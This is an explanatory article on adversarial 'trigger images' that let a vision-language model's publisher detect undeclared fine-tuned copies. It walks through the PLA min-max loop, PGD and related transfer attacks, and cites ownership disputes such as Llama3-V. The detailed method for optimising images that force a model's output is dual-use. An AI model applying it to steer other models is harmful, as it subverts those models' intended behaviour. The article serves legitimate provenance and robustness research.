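# Adversarial trigger images optimised to survive fine-tuning

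## What are these trigger images for?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and a text question and writes a text answer. Many companies and university groups publish their models' weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how a model responds. Anyone can then download the model, fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and offer the result to customers. Some people do this without saying where the model came from, and trigger images help the publisher detect it. A trigger image is an ordinary photograph with faint pixel changes, computed so that the publisher's model gives a specific, irrelevant answer to a specific question. If a competitor's model gives the same odd answer to the same image and question, and unrelated models respond normally, the publisher has evidence that the competitor started from its weights.

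But fine-tuning usually destroys the effect. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy, the Parameter Learning Attack (PLA), in *Tracking the Copyright of Large Vision-Language Models through Parameter Learning Adversarial Images*. PLA optimises the image against a copy of the model whose weights keep changing to make the prearranged answer less likely.

### Undeclared derivatives

One well-documented dispute began at the end of May 2024, when two Stanford undergraduates, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, and a third researcher, Mustafa Aljadery, released a vision-language model called Llama3-V. Within days, a user posting as pzc163 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, accused them of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The user pointed out in a discussion thread that the two models' code and configuration matched, apart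 from some renamed variables.

The MiniCPM team investigated and posted its findings in the same thread. The Llama3-V weights ran on MiniCPM's code once the team had changed the parameter names. A test with ancient writing gave stronger evidence. The team had used unpublished scans of bamboo slips from China's Warring States period (475 to 221 BC) to train its model to read the characters on them. It gave 1,000 such images to several models built on the same language model, Llama 3, and counted identical readings. MiniCPM and Llama3-V agreed on 87% of the images, while no other pair of models agreed on any. MiniCPM misread 194 of the images and Llama3-V misread 236, and they had 182 of these errors in common. The students conceded that "our architecture is very similar", apologised and said they had taken the model down, according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises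 over claims they copied Chinese project*.

The bamboo characters happened to do what a trigger image is designed to do, because only MiniCPM and its copies would give those particular answers to a question about them. Few publishers have an unannounced skill in their model, and in later disputes the evidence came from other sources. In January 2026 the Korean company Naver Cloud faced questions about a model it had entered in a government project for home-grown AI, after developers compared weights and found that its image-processing component was nearly identical to one from Alibaba, with a cosine similarity of 99.51%. Naver admitted using Alibaba's component (Lee, 2026, *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*), and the project eliminated the company. Such a comparison requires both sets of weights. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor confirmed that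 Composer 2, its model for writing software, was built on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. A developer had intercepted the product's network traffic and read the model's name in it, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Moonshot's Kimi account then described the arrangement as an authorised partnership, according to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*, so an undeclared derivative may still be licensed.

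The newest case, from November 2026, is Agentaus 1, a language model that the Australian company Trellis Data advertised as entirely Australian. Users ran an online fingerprint test on it three times, and each time the result was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese open model, according to *中国一开源，全球都自研* (2026), a story on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网). Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) also reported the connection.

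Trigger images are for publishers whose only evidence about a closed service is its answers, because they have no weights to compare and no leaked name.

### How the model is built, and what fine-tuning changes

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. The model has a simple three-part design, in which a picture passes through a vision encoder, then a projector, then a language model.

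The vision encoder is CLIP, a network that learned from matching photographs with captions. It takes the picture at 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 squares. For each square it produces a list of numbers describing what is there. The language model cannot use these lists as they stand, since it works with lists of its own, one for each word or piece of a word (a token). The projector translates. In the first version of LLaVA it was a single matrix, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) could write the whole step as

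$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

where $Z_v$ stands for the encoder's output and $H_v$ for the translated lists, which have the same length as those of ordinary words. LLaVA-1.5 has a small two-layer network in place of the matrix. The language model then receives the picture's tokens and the question's tokens in one sequence and writes its answer a token at a time, computing at each step how probable every possible next token is.

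Most of the seven billion weights are in the language model, Vicuna-7B, which has 32 layers to the encoder's 24. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes, so the model usually tested in research on undeclared derivatives is itself a declared derivative. Vicuna's origin is presumably why Wang and colleagues list the language model as LLaMA-2.

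LLaVA's developers trained it in two stages. First they adjusted only the projector, on 558,000 captioned pictures, until the language model could use its output. Then they trained the projector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and good responses. They kept the encoder frozen in both stages.

Someone who fine-tunes the published model in effect adds another stage, with examples from their own field: questions about paintings, say, or about diagrams of molecules. In full fine-tuning, every weight in the parts under training can move. This takes a lot of memory, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which is now very common. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and trains a small addition to it:

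$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. Their product has the same shape as $W_0$, but together they have far fewer numbers to train. A typical attention matrix in Vicuna-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, meaning that $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and discard $B$ and $A$, which leaves a model of the same size and shape as the original. Hu and colleagues restricted their experiments to the attention layers, but *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the technique as an addition to every linear layer.

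In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, both kinds of fine-tuning change the projector and the language model but not the vision encoder, as in the second stage of LLaVA's own training. The encoder therefore turns a given image into the same 576 lists of numbers in the derivative as in the original, and fine-tuning can only affect how the projector and language model process them.

### The picture, the question and the answer

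Training a model means calculating, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the desired answer more or less likely, and then adjusting the weight accordingly. Someone who has the model can hold its weights fixed and use the same calculation to adjust the pixels of an image instead. Repeating this hundreds of times produces an adversarial image, which looks much as it did before but makes the model produce an output of the attacker's choosing. Researchers have mostly treated such images as a security problem, but Wang and colleagues use them to benefit the model's publisher.

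The perturbation budget is a chosen limit on how far the pixels may move, and for trigger images it is usually 16/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, and none of them may end up more than 16 steps from where it began, about 6% of the range. The limit on each value is small, but a picture at LLaVA-1.5's input size has 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 such values, and the search can adjust all of them at once.

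A complete trigger consists of an altered picture, a trigger question to send with it and the target answer that the two together should produce. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is "Detecting copyright." and the target answer is "ICLR Conference.", after the machine-learning conference that published their paper. The picture starts as a randomly chosen photograph from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and normally has no connection with either text. The model should not mention the conference when shown the unaltered photograph, because the target answer is supposed to depend on the altered pixels. The other four pairs in the paper are just as odd. For example, "Please stop." should produce "I'm playing games.", and "Exercise now!" should produce "Time flies so fast."

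The question-answer pairs are deliberately odd, because a target answer that a model might plausibly give anyway would produce false matches. Xia, Ma and colleagues (2026), who reuse the same five pairs for a later method in *Echoes of Ownership*, add that a rare pair also guards against a model hallucinating the target answer. The question should be rare too, because if the user's fine-tuning data contained it, training would teach the derivative some other response. The one everyday question among the five, "Describe the image." with the answer "I won't tell.", did worst after fine-tuning, while "Please stop." did best. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely "Please stop." appears as a question in the training data, but they inferred this rather than counting how often it appears.

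The question cannot be too strange. A string of random characters would be rarer than any English sentence, but a user watching for ownership tests could recognise it and make the model refuse to respond. Wang and colleagues therefore used meaningful phrases. Even so, a publisher would have to invent its own pairs and keep them private, because anyone can now block the phrase "Detecting copyright."

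### What the publisher can see and what it needs

An unlicensed user has the original model's weights, can fine-tune them on any private data, and then denies the connection. The publisher does not know the user's training data or task, and cannot inspect the resulting weights. It has only black-box access, meaning it can send the suspect model pictures and questions and read the answers. The publisher therefore has to compute the trigger images on the original model, before it knows what the derivative looks like.

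Xia and colleagues also assume that the user has too little computing power to retrain the whole model. This is reasonable, since someone who could train a model from scratch would have less reason to take one, but commercial derivatives can still move a long way from their base. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into its own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The LLaVA derivatives in Wang and colleagues' experiments are adapted much more lightly, with three passes through a specialised dataset.

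The publisher searches for the trigger after release and changes only a picture, so the released model stays the same. Planted marks, such as those of Instructional Fingerprinting, require the publisher to train the model before release to memorise secret question-and-answer pairs, which takes computing time and may alter the model's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues state formally what a trigger has to achieve. Write $F_{\Theta}$ for the original model with its weights $\Theta$, $F_{\tilde{\Theta}}$ for a derivative with altered weights, and $G_{\Psi}$ for an unrelated model. With the trigger image $\hat{x}$, the trigger question $\hat{q}$ and the target answer $\hat{a}$, the conditions are

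$$F_{\Theta}(\hat{x},\hat{q}) = \hat{a}, \qquad F_{\tilde{\Theta}}(\hat{x},\hat{q}) = \hat{a}, \qquad G_{\Psi}(\hat{x},\hat{q}) \neq \hat{a}.$$

A trigger image should produce the target answer in the original model and its derivatives, but not in unrelated models. A photograph with the words "ICLR Conference" printed across it in large letters might well produce that answer in LLaVA and all its derivatives, but it could do the same in any other model that can read text, so the answer would not show that a model was derived from LLaVA. An image that exploits some fine detail of the original's weights would not affect unrelated models, but it might stop working on the derivatives as soon as those weights change. The publisher needs an image that depends on something the original and its derivatives share and other models lack, and has to find it without access to any of the derivatives it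 is meant to identify.

No trigger meets the conditions for every possible derivative, so in practice researchers make many triggers and count. The target match rate is the share of trigger queries that produce the target answer:

$$\text{target match rate} = \frac{\text{trigger queries that produce the target answer}}{\text{all trigger queries sent}}$$

Wang and colleagues combine 200 photographs with their five question-and-answer pairs to make 1,000 queries for each suspect model. If 550 of those return the target answer, the rate is 55%. Xia and colleagues call this rate the attack success rate. The publisher wants it to be high for derivatives of its model and zero or close to it for unrelated models.

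A response counts as a match if it contains the exact target or means the same thing, so "I will not tell you" would presumably match "I won't tell." Matches for "ICLR Conference." are fairly easy to judge, but for the more conversational targets someone has to decide how close a paraphrase must be. A lenient judge will report a higher match rate than a strict one for the same answers.

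## Why does an ordinary adversarial image fail once the model is fine-tuned?

### The ordinary attack

The ordinary attack computes the trigger image on the original model and leaves the model's weights fixed throughout. It first needs a measure of how far the model is from giving the target answer, and for this it uses the cross-entropy loss. If the target answer $\hat{a}$ consists of the tokens $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_T$, the loss for an image $x'$ is

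$$\mathcal{L}(x';\Theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\Theta}\left(\hat{a}_t \mid x', \hat{q}, \hat{a}_{<t}\right)$$

At each position, the model receives the image, the trigger question and the earlier tokens of the target answer, and assigns a probability to the next target token. A probability close to 1 adds almost nothing to the loss, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. An unaltered photograph has a high loss because the model is very unlikely to reply "ICLR Conference." to it.

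The attack then calculates the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value. This calculation runs backwards through the language model, the projector and the vision encoder to the picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the result to change the picture slightly, and repeats:

$$x' \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x' - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}(x';\Theta)\big)\Big)$$

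*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the usual form of this rule, which has a plus sign because an attacker normally wants to raise the loss on the correct answer. A publisher making a trigger subtracts instead, to lower the loss on the target answer.

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so all 338,688 values in a LLaVA-1.5 picture move by the same amount $\alpha$, some up and some down. This suits an attack that limits the change to each value separately. To a first approximation, the step lowers the loss by $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the most any step can achieve if no value moves by more than $\alpha$. The clipping operation, which is the "projection" in the method's name, pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from where it started.

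Wang and colleagues run 1,000 steps with $\alpha = 1/255$ and $\epsilon = 16/255$. Each step moves a pixel value by one brightness level, so the value can reach the 16-level limit after 16 steps. The remaining 984 steps improve the choice of which values to raise and which to lower.

### What happens when the weights move

Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights from $\Theta$ to $\Theta + \Delta$. If $\Delta$ is small, the loss of the finished trigger image on the new weights is approximately

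$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{x};\Theta+\Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\hat{x};\Theta) + \nabla_{\Theta}\mathcal{L}(\hat{x};\Theta)\cdot\Delta$$

The first term on the right is the loss on the original model, and the ordinary attack lowers only this term. The second term is the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Many different images can produce the target answer on the original model. Some would still produce it after the weights change, but the ordinary search does not favour these over images that depend on a delicate balance between the weights.

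The formula underestimates how much the loss can rise when it is already very low. A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the target token scores 4.6 points higher than the other, its probability is 99% and its loss is 0.01. The slope of the loss at this point is about 0.01 per point of score difference, so the formula predicts that reducing the target's score by five points would add only 0.05 to the loss. In fact, the target would then score 0.4 points lower than the other token, its probability would fall to 40%, and its loss would rise to 0.91.

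It is more informative to apply the same expansion to the lead itself, written $m$:

$$m(\hat{x};\Theta+\Delta) \approx m(\hat{x};\Theta) + \nabla_{\Theta}m(\hat{x};\Theta)\cdot\Delta$$

The target token stops being the model's top choice once fine-tuning reduces its lead over the other tokens by more than the original lead. A very low loss on the original model means that the lead was large there, but it does not show how quickly the lead shrinks as the weights change. Losing one token can be enough to keep the output from matching the target, because the model chooses each later token based on the ones it has already written.

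Fine-tuning probably shrinks the target answer's lead over other answers. The user's data contains nothing about the trigger, but each example makes an answer that fits its picture more probable, and the target answer never fits the trigger image. Wang and colleagues designed PLA on the expectation that derivatives resist the target. Their loss curves also show that a low loss on the original model does not reliably predict success on derivatives. The ordinary attack reaches a lower loss than PLA does, yet its triggers almost never work on derivatives.

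They call this overfitting to the original model, a description researchers had already applied to adversarial images for classifiers, networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) computed images on one classifier, Inception v3, and tried them on another, Inception v4. Images made in a single large step fooled Inception v3 72.3% of the time and Inception v4 28.2% of the time. Images optimised more thoroughly, in repeated small steps, fooled Inception v3 every time but Inception v4 only 22.8% of the time. However, these two networks differ in architecture, whereas a fine-tuned model shares its architecture and most of its learning with the original.

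*SIF* (Zhao, Lou and Zheng, 2026), which proposes a rival kind of trigger image, provides a closer test. The researchers made ordinary triggers on LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested them on altered copies of the model. With the weights stored less precisely, at 8 bits each, 64% of the triggers worked. At 4 bits, where coarser rounding changes the weights more, 31% worked. Across six fully fine-tuned versions, an average of 3% worked.

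Ordinary triggers do not always fail. In the same paper's tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer model from Alibaba, they worked 51% of the time on a version fine-tuned on ARC-AGI-1, a set of 767 grid puzzles, and 36% of the time on a version fine-tuned on V7W, a set of questions about everyday photographs. On the other four versions, the rate was 8% or lower. Training on 767 puzzles may have changed the weights very little, which would fit the first-order account. But V7W is far larger, so dataset size cannot be the whole explanation.

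### Methods made for other kinds of transfer

Researchers have long tried to make adversarial images work on models other than the one used to compute them. Wang and colleagues tested whether three methods developed for this also help after fine-tuning. The table gives average results for six fully fine-tuned derivatives of LLaVA-1.5.

| Method | What varies during the search, apart from the image | Average target match rate |
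|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | Nothing | 2% |
| MIM | The weight given to earlier gradients | 4% |
| DIM | The size and position of the picture | 5% |
| CroPA | The numerical form of the question | 2% |
| PLA | The model's weights | 52% |

Dong and colleagues introduced the momentum iterative method (MIM). Instead of following only the latest gradient, it keeps a running total:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}\rVert_1}$$

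The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old total to keep, and the picture then moves according to the sign of $g_{k+1}$. Momentum steadies the search and helps it escape poor solutions. In the classifier experiment, it raised success on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. But every gradient in the total comes from the same set of weights, so momentum changes the path of the search without providing any information about how the chosen picture will perform when the weights change.

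Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, proposed the diverse inputs method (DIM). At each step, the method has a 50% chance of randomly resizing the picture and adding a blank border before computing the gradient. A pattern that survives this depends less on how one network processes pixels, which helps if the next network processes them differently. In their tests, success on Inception v4 rose from 14.8% to 35.5%. But a typical LLaVA derivative keeps the original's vision encoder, so it doesn't have the difference in pixel processing that DIM prepares the image for.

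The third method is the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), from Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*. Its purpose is to find one picture that produces the same answer whatever the question. It adds a perturbation $\delta_v$ to the picture and another, $\delta_t$, to the lists of numbers that represent the question, and adjusts them in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\delta_v}\max_{\delta_t}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_v+\delta_v,\; x_t+\delta_t),\, T\big)$$

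Here $f$ is the model, $x_v$ is the picture, $x_t$ is the question and $T$ is the target text. CroPA changes the picture to make the target text more probable, while changing the question to make it less probable. After the search, it discards the changes to the question. Of the three, CroPA is the closest in form to PLA, which applies the opposing updates to the weights.

A publisher chooses the trigger question and can send it word for word, so they gain little from an image that also works with other questions. Altering the numbers that represent the question may imitate a slight change in how the first layer processes it, but fine-tuning changes weights in many layers, and those weights also process the image's tokens. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the images almost never worked on models with very different architectures, and they transferred between two related models, BLIP-2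 and InstructBLIP, about 10% of the time.

The success rates for MIM and DIM on classifiers also came from a much easier task, in which any wrong label counted as a success. A trigger has to produce one particular answer, so a method that reliably causes errors in other models may do very little to make them write "ICLR Conference."

Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on their own six fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5. DIM averaged 4% and CroPA between 3% and 4%, hardly better than the ordinary attack's 3%, while PLA reached about 26%. Their CroPA figure is less certain because they describe CroPA as a method that diversifies or crops the input, which does not match the published method. On Qwen2.5-VL, DIM averaged 22% against about 19% for the ordinary attack. In both papers, the older methods add at most a few percentage points, but the size of PLA's advantage differs between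 the two.

### Adding random noise to the weights

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler repair that does vary the weights. Their random noise attack (RNA) runs the ordinary attack on a slightly different copy of the model at each step:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + \lambda\cdot\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

$\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ stands for random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, one for each weight, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the noise. The researchers had observed that fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so each noisy copy can roughly imitate a fine-tuned model. An image that keeps producing the target answer on these copies should depend less on the exact values of the weights.

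Averaging over the noise shows more precisely what this achieves. If $s = \lambda\sigma$ is the typical change in a weight, then for small $s$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x';\Theta')\big] \approx \mathcal{L}(x';\Theta) + \frac{s^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial\Theta_i^2}$$

The first-order term disappears because each weight is as likely to go up as down. This leaves a penalty on curvature, meaning how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move away from $\Theta$. The attack therefore selects images whose loss stays low throughout a small region around the original weights. This raised the average match rate under full fine-tuning from 2% to 16%, and Zhao and colleagues measured a similar rise on LLaVA-1.5, from 3% to 14%.

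Wang and colleagues point out two weaknesses in RNA. The first is that the publisher doesn't know how much noise to add, because fine-tuning moves the weights further for some tasks than for others and the publisher doesn't know the task. Too little noise barely changes the attack, and too much damages the model until its gradients are no longer useful. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) had the same problem in *LGV* when they added Gaussian noise to an image classifier's weights to improve transfer. Only a narrow range of noise sizes raised the success rate.

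The other weakness is that fine-tuning does not move weights at random. It follows the gradients of the training examples. A random movement is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any one sensitive direction when there are billions of directions available. For $n$ weights and a random movement of length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the typical change in the target token's lead is about

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\Theta}m\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

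Moving the weights the same distance in the most harmful direction would change the lead by $\sqrt{n}$ times as much, which is about 84,000 times for a model with seven billion weights. Real fine-tuning will be far from that direction, but even a slight alignment with it would do far more damage than noise of equal size. LoRA also differs from Gaussian noise in that a rank-8 addition changes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix along at most eight independent directions, while the noise spreads its changes over all 4,096.

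Gubri and colleagues compared the effects of adding noise to a ResNet-50 classifier and training it further, by measuring how often images made on each version fooled a separately trained ResNet-50. Images made on the unmodified classifier succeeded 45.3% of the time, and those made on noisy copies succeeded 60.6% of the time. The researchers then continued training the classifier at a high learning rate and saved its weights four times in each pass through the data. Using a different saved copy at each step of the attack raised the success rate to 95.4%.

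Part of that gain came from the region of weights the extra training had reached. Averaging the saved weights and adding random noise to the average already gave 90.2% success. The saved copies had a clearer advantage on Inception v3, a less similar classifier, with 25.3% success against 13.5%. The experiment supports using gradient-based weight changes, but it tested separately trained classifiers and counted any wrong label as a success.

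### Earlier fingerprints made on altered weights

Before PLA, researchers had already used altered models to make fingerprints, images that identify copies of a classifier. In *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the inventors of PLA, designed fingerprints to survive pruning, which shrinks a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. They optimised images on the classifier VGG-16, adding random noise between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ to its weights. They started from random pixels, so they had no photograph to preserve.

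Without noise, 60% of the fingerprints still worked after pruning 40% of the weights, and 25% worked after pruning 80%. These rates rose to 90% and 60% with $\delta = 0.001$, and to 99% and 98% with $\delta = 0.007$. But noise also made the images more effective on VGG-19, a separate classifier that they were not supposed to affect. The rate there was 47% without noise, 60% with $\delta = 0.001$ and 95% with $\delta = 0.007$. Strong noise therefore made the fingerprints very resistant to pruning but nearly useless as evidence. An image that so many altered copies label "strawberry" may simply contain features that most classifiers associate with strawberries.

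The team reduced the problem by filtering coarse patterns out of the images. With $\delta = 0.001$, this lowered the rate on VGG-19 to 24%, while 89% of the fingerprints still survived 40% pruning. The danger may be smaller for trigger images, because a vision-language model is less likely to write a whole odd sentence by accident than a classifier is to pick one label from a list. Still, a publisher who increases the noise has to check unrelated models as well as derivatives.

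Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, trained altered models instead of imitating them with noise. For a small classifier of tiny pictures in ten categories, they trained 18 copies on labels that the original had supplied, and 18 unrelated models on the correct labels. They then looked for images with a high value of

$$\mathrm{Confer}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{R},x;t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{S},x;t)\,\big(1-\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{R},x;t)\big)$$

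$\mathrm{Transfer}$ is the share of models in a group that give image $x$ the label $t$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the group of copies and $\mathcal{R}$ is the group of unrelated models. The score is high only if the copies give the label and the unrelated models do not. The team kept images that scored at least 0.95. PLA has nothing like the second factor, because its search includes no unrelated models.

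The fingerprints survived four kinds of fine-tuning and the removal of up to 80% of the weights. Only 15% worked after adversarial training, in which someone trains a copy from scratch to resist adversarial images. A larger perturbation budget again made the images less specific. On average, images with the smallest budget worked on 85% of new copies and 42% of new unrelated models, while those with the largest worked on 98% and 75%.

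Optimising against several related models may help with vision-language models too. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial images partly transfer to later checkpoints of the same model, but less so as training continues. The images transferred much better when they were optimised against several closely related models at once.

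This would be possible for a model the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it would take a lot of computation. Each fine-tuning run took Zhao and colleagues 3 to 10 hours on an H100, a high-end data-centre processor, so eighteen derivatives would take 54 to 180 hours. Their weights alone would occupy about 250 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. The publisher would also have to guess which datasets resemble the unknown user's. PLA needs no such datasets, because it updates a single copy of the model using only the trigger.

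## How does the min-max optimisation work?

PLA runs the ordinary attack and a small amount of training at the same time. The attack changes the picture so that the target answer becomes more probable. The training changes a copy of the model so that the same answer to the same picture becomes less probable. In the notation of the last section, Wang and colleagues want to solve

$$\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \max_{\Theta'}\ \mathcal{L}(x';\Theta')$$

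Here $x$ is the original photograph, $\Theta'$ denotes the copy's weights, and the condition under "min" is the perturbation budget. For each picture, the maximisation finds the weights that make the target answer least probable. The minimisation then finds the picture for which that lowest probability is highest.

The problem as written has no useful solution, because the formula puts no limit on $\Theta'$. With seven billion weights to adjust, some setting will always make the target answer extremely unlikely for every possible picture. PLA avoids this by repeatedly making a small change to the weights and then a small change to the picture, without ever solving the inner problem. The step sizes and the number of rounds therefore determine how much resistance the picture has to overcome.

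### The loop, step by step

1. Copy the original weights, $\Theta' \leftarrow \Theta$, and start from the unaltered photograph, $x' \leftarrow x$.
2. Give the copy the picture and the trigger question, and compute the loss on the target answer, $\mathcal{L}(x';\Theta')$.
3. Compute the slope of this loss with respect to every weight, clip it, and move the weights uphill: $\Theta' \leftarrow \Theta' + \beta\cdot\mathrm{clip}\left(\nabla_{\Theta'}\mathcal{L}\right)$.
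4. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and move each value one step downhill: $x' \leftarrow x' - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x'}\mathcal{L}\right)$.
5. Pull back any pixel value that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from the photograph.
6. Go back to step 2 until 1,000 rounds are complete. Then keep the picture and throw away the copy.

Step 3 is the only addition to the ordinary attack. The model learning rate $\beta$ sets how strongly the copy resists. Step 3 uses the size of each gradient component as well as its sign, so the weights with the most influence on the target answer move the most.

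Nothing in PLA's loop is random, so the same photograph, question and answer give the same trigger each time, apart from rounding differences. Xia and colleagues, whose later method uses the same loop, describe the weight updates in both RNA and PLA as "stochastic and uncontrolled", but this is true only of RNA.

Each picture gets a fresh copy of the original weights. Xia and colleagues say their method does this because resistance the copy learned against one picture would otherwise carry over to the next.

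Wang and colleagues' pseudocode and equations differ on which weights are used to update the picture. The pseudocode computes a single loss and uses it for both updates, so the pixel slopes come from the weights as they were before step 3. In the equation for the picture update, the loss already uses the new weights. Xia and colleagues' pseudocode is ambiguous on the same point, because it lists the picture's loss after the weight update but runs the model only once, before both steps.

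The difference in the result is probably small. If both updates share one loss, the picture is always one weight update behind, so its first step is identical to a step of the ordinary attack. The difference in computation is larger. Running the model, calculating backwards to the pixels and calculating the weight slopes each take about the same amount of arithmetic. The ordinary attack needs the first two in every round, while PLA with a shared loss needs all three, or 1.5 times the arithmetic. If the picture update uses the new weights, PLA has to run the model and calculate backwards to the pixels a second time, for a total of 2.5 times the ordinary attack's arithmetic. The publisher repeats this a million times for a full set of 1,000 triggers with 1,000 rounds each.

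PLA also needs more memory. At 16 bits per weight, LLaVA-1.5-7B's weights take about 14 gigabytes, and their slopes take about another 14. This is still much less than training usually requires, because plain uphill steps don't use the running averages that common training methods store for every weight.

### How far the weights can move

Wang and colleagues keep the pixel settings of the ordinary attack. They set the model learning rate to 0.0001 and the clipping threshold to 0.005. The product of these two numbers is the furthest that clipping allows a move in one round:

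$$10^{-4} \times (5\times 10^{-3}) = 5\times 10^{-7}$$

Over 1,000 rounds, the total move is at most $5\times 10^{-4}$, and it reaches that limit only if every round takes the largest allowed step in the same direction.

Clipping by value applies this limit to each weight's slope separately and cuts down any slope that exceeds it. Clipping by norm treats the slopes of all the weights as one long list and shrinks the whole list if its overall length exceeds the limit. Both are common in machine learning, and Wang and colleagues do not say which they used. Xia and colleagues, who set both the learning rate and the threshold to 0.0005, do not say either. With seven billion weights, Wang and colleagues' settings would limit the slopes very differently under the two methods.

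| | Clipping by value | Clipping by norm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in one round | 0.0000005 for each weight | 0.0000005 for all weights together |
| Limit over 1,000 rounds, whole list of weights | About 42 | 0.0005 |
| Limit over 1,000 rounds, typical weight | 0.0005 | About 0.000000006 |

The results suggest clipping by value. Suppose that the slopes have an overall length of 10, a figure chosen only for illustration. Under clipping by norm, PLA would shrink them to a length of 0.005, and one uphill step would raise the loss by

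$$10^{-4}\times 0.005\times 10 = 0.000005$$

A thousand such steps would raise it by only 0.005, which changes to the image could easily offset. PLA would then produce almost the same triggers as the ordinary attack, but in practice its triggers survive fine-tuning far more often.

Clipping by value would leave most of the same slopes unchanged. A gradient length of 10 spread over seven billion weights means a typical slope of about 0.00012 per weight, roughly one-fortieth of the threshold. Most weights would therefore stop far short of the 0.0005 limit, since only those with unusually steep slopes reach the threshold. One step would raise the loss by $10^{-4}\times 10^2 = 0.01$, and 1,000 steps could raise it by 10 if the slopes stayed as steep. Resistance of this size would force the picture to change.

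Low numerical precision could also stop the weights from changing. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their derivatives in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, but they do not give the precision of the trigger loop. Near 0.02, a common size for a weight in such models, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A step of 0.0000005 is less than a hundredth of that gap, so if the loop also used bfloat16, rounding would undo the step every round and the weight would be unchanged after 1,000 rounds. Only weights smaller than about 0.00024 could change, or around 1% of them if the weights follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.02.

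In the 32-bit format, adjacent numbers near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart, so steps of this size change the stored weights. The weights and slopes then take about 56 gigabytes in total. Anyone who repeats the method should check that the copy's weights change, because a loop that keeps them in bfloat16 could become close to the ordinary attack without producing an error message.

### Why resistance should help

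The usual argument starts from a simplified version of the problem. Suppose that the weights may move any distance up to $\rho$ from the original, in any direction. If $\rho$ is small, the loss changes almost in a straight line, and the worst that can happen is

$$\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\rho}\mathcal{L}(x';\Theta+\Delta) \approx \mathcal{L}(x';\Theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla_\Theta\mathcal{L}(x';\Theta)\rVert$$

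The most harmful change $\Delta$ points along the slope, as the weight update in step 3 does when nothing is clipped. Unlike the ordinary attack, a search that lowers the whole expression must also keep the second term small, so it tends to find images whose loss depends little on the exact weights. Because the expression accounts for the most harmful change, it also accounts for every other change of the same length, including whichever one an unknown user's fine-tuning makes.

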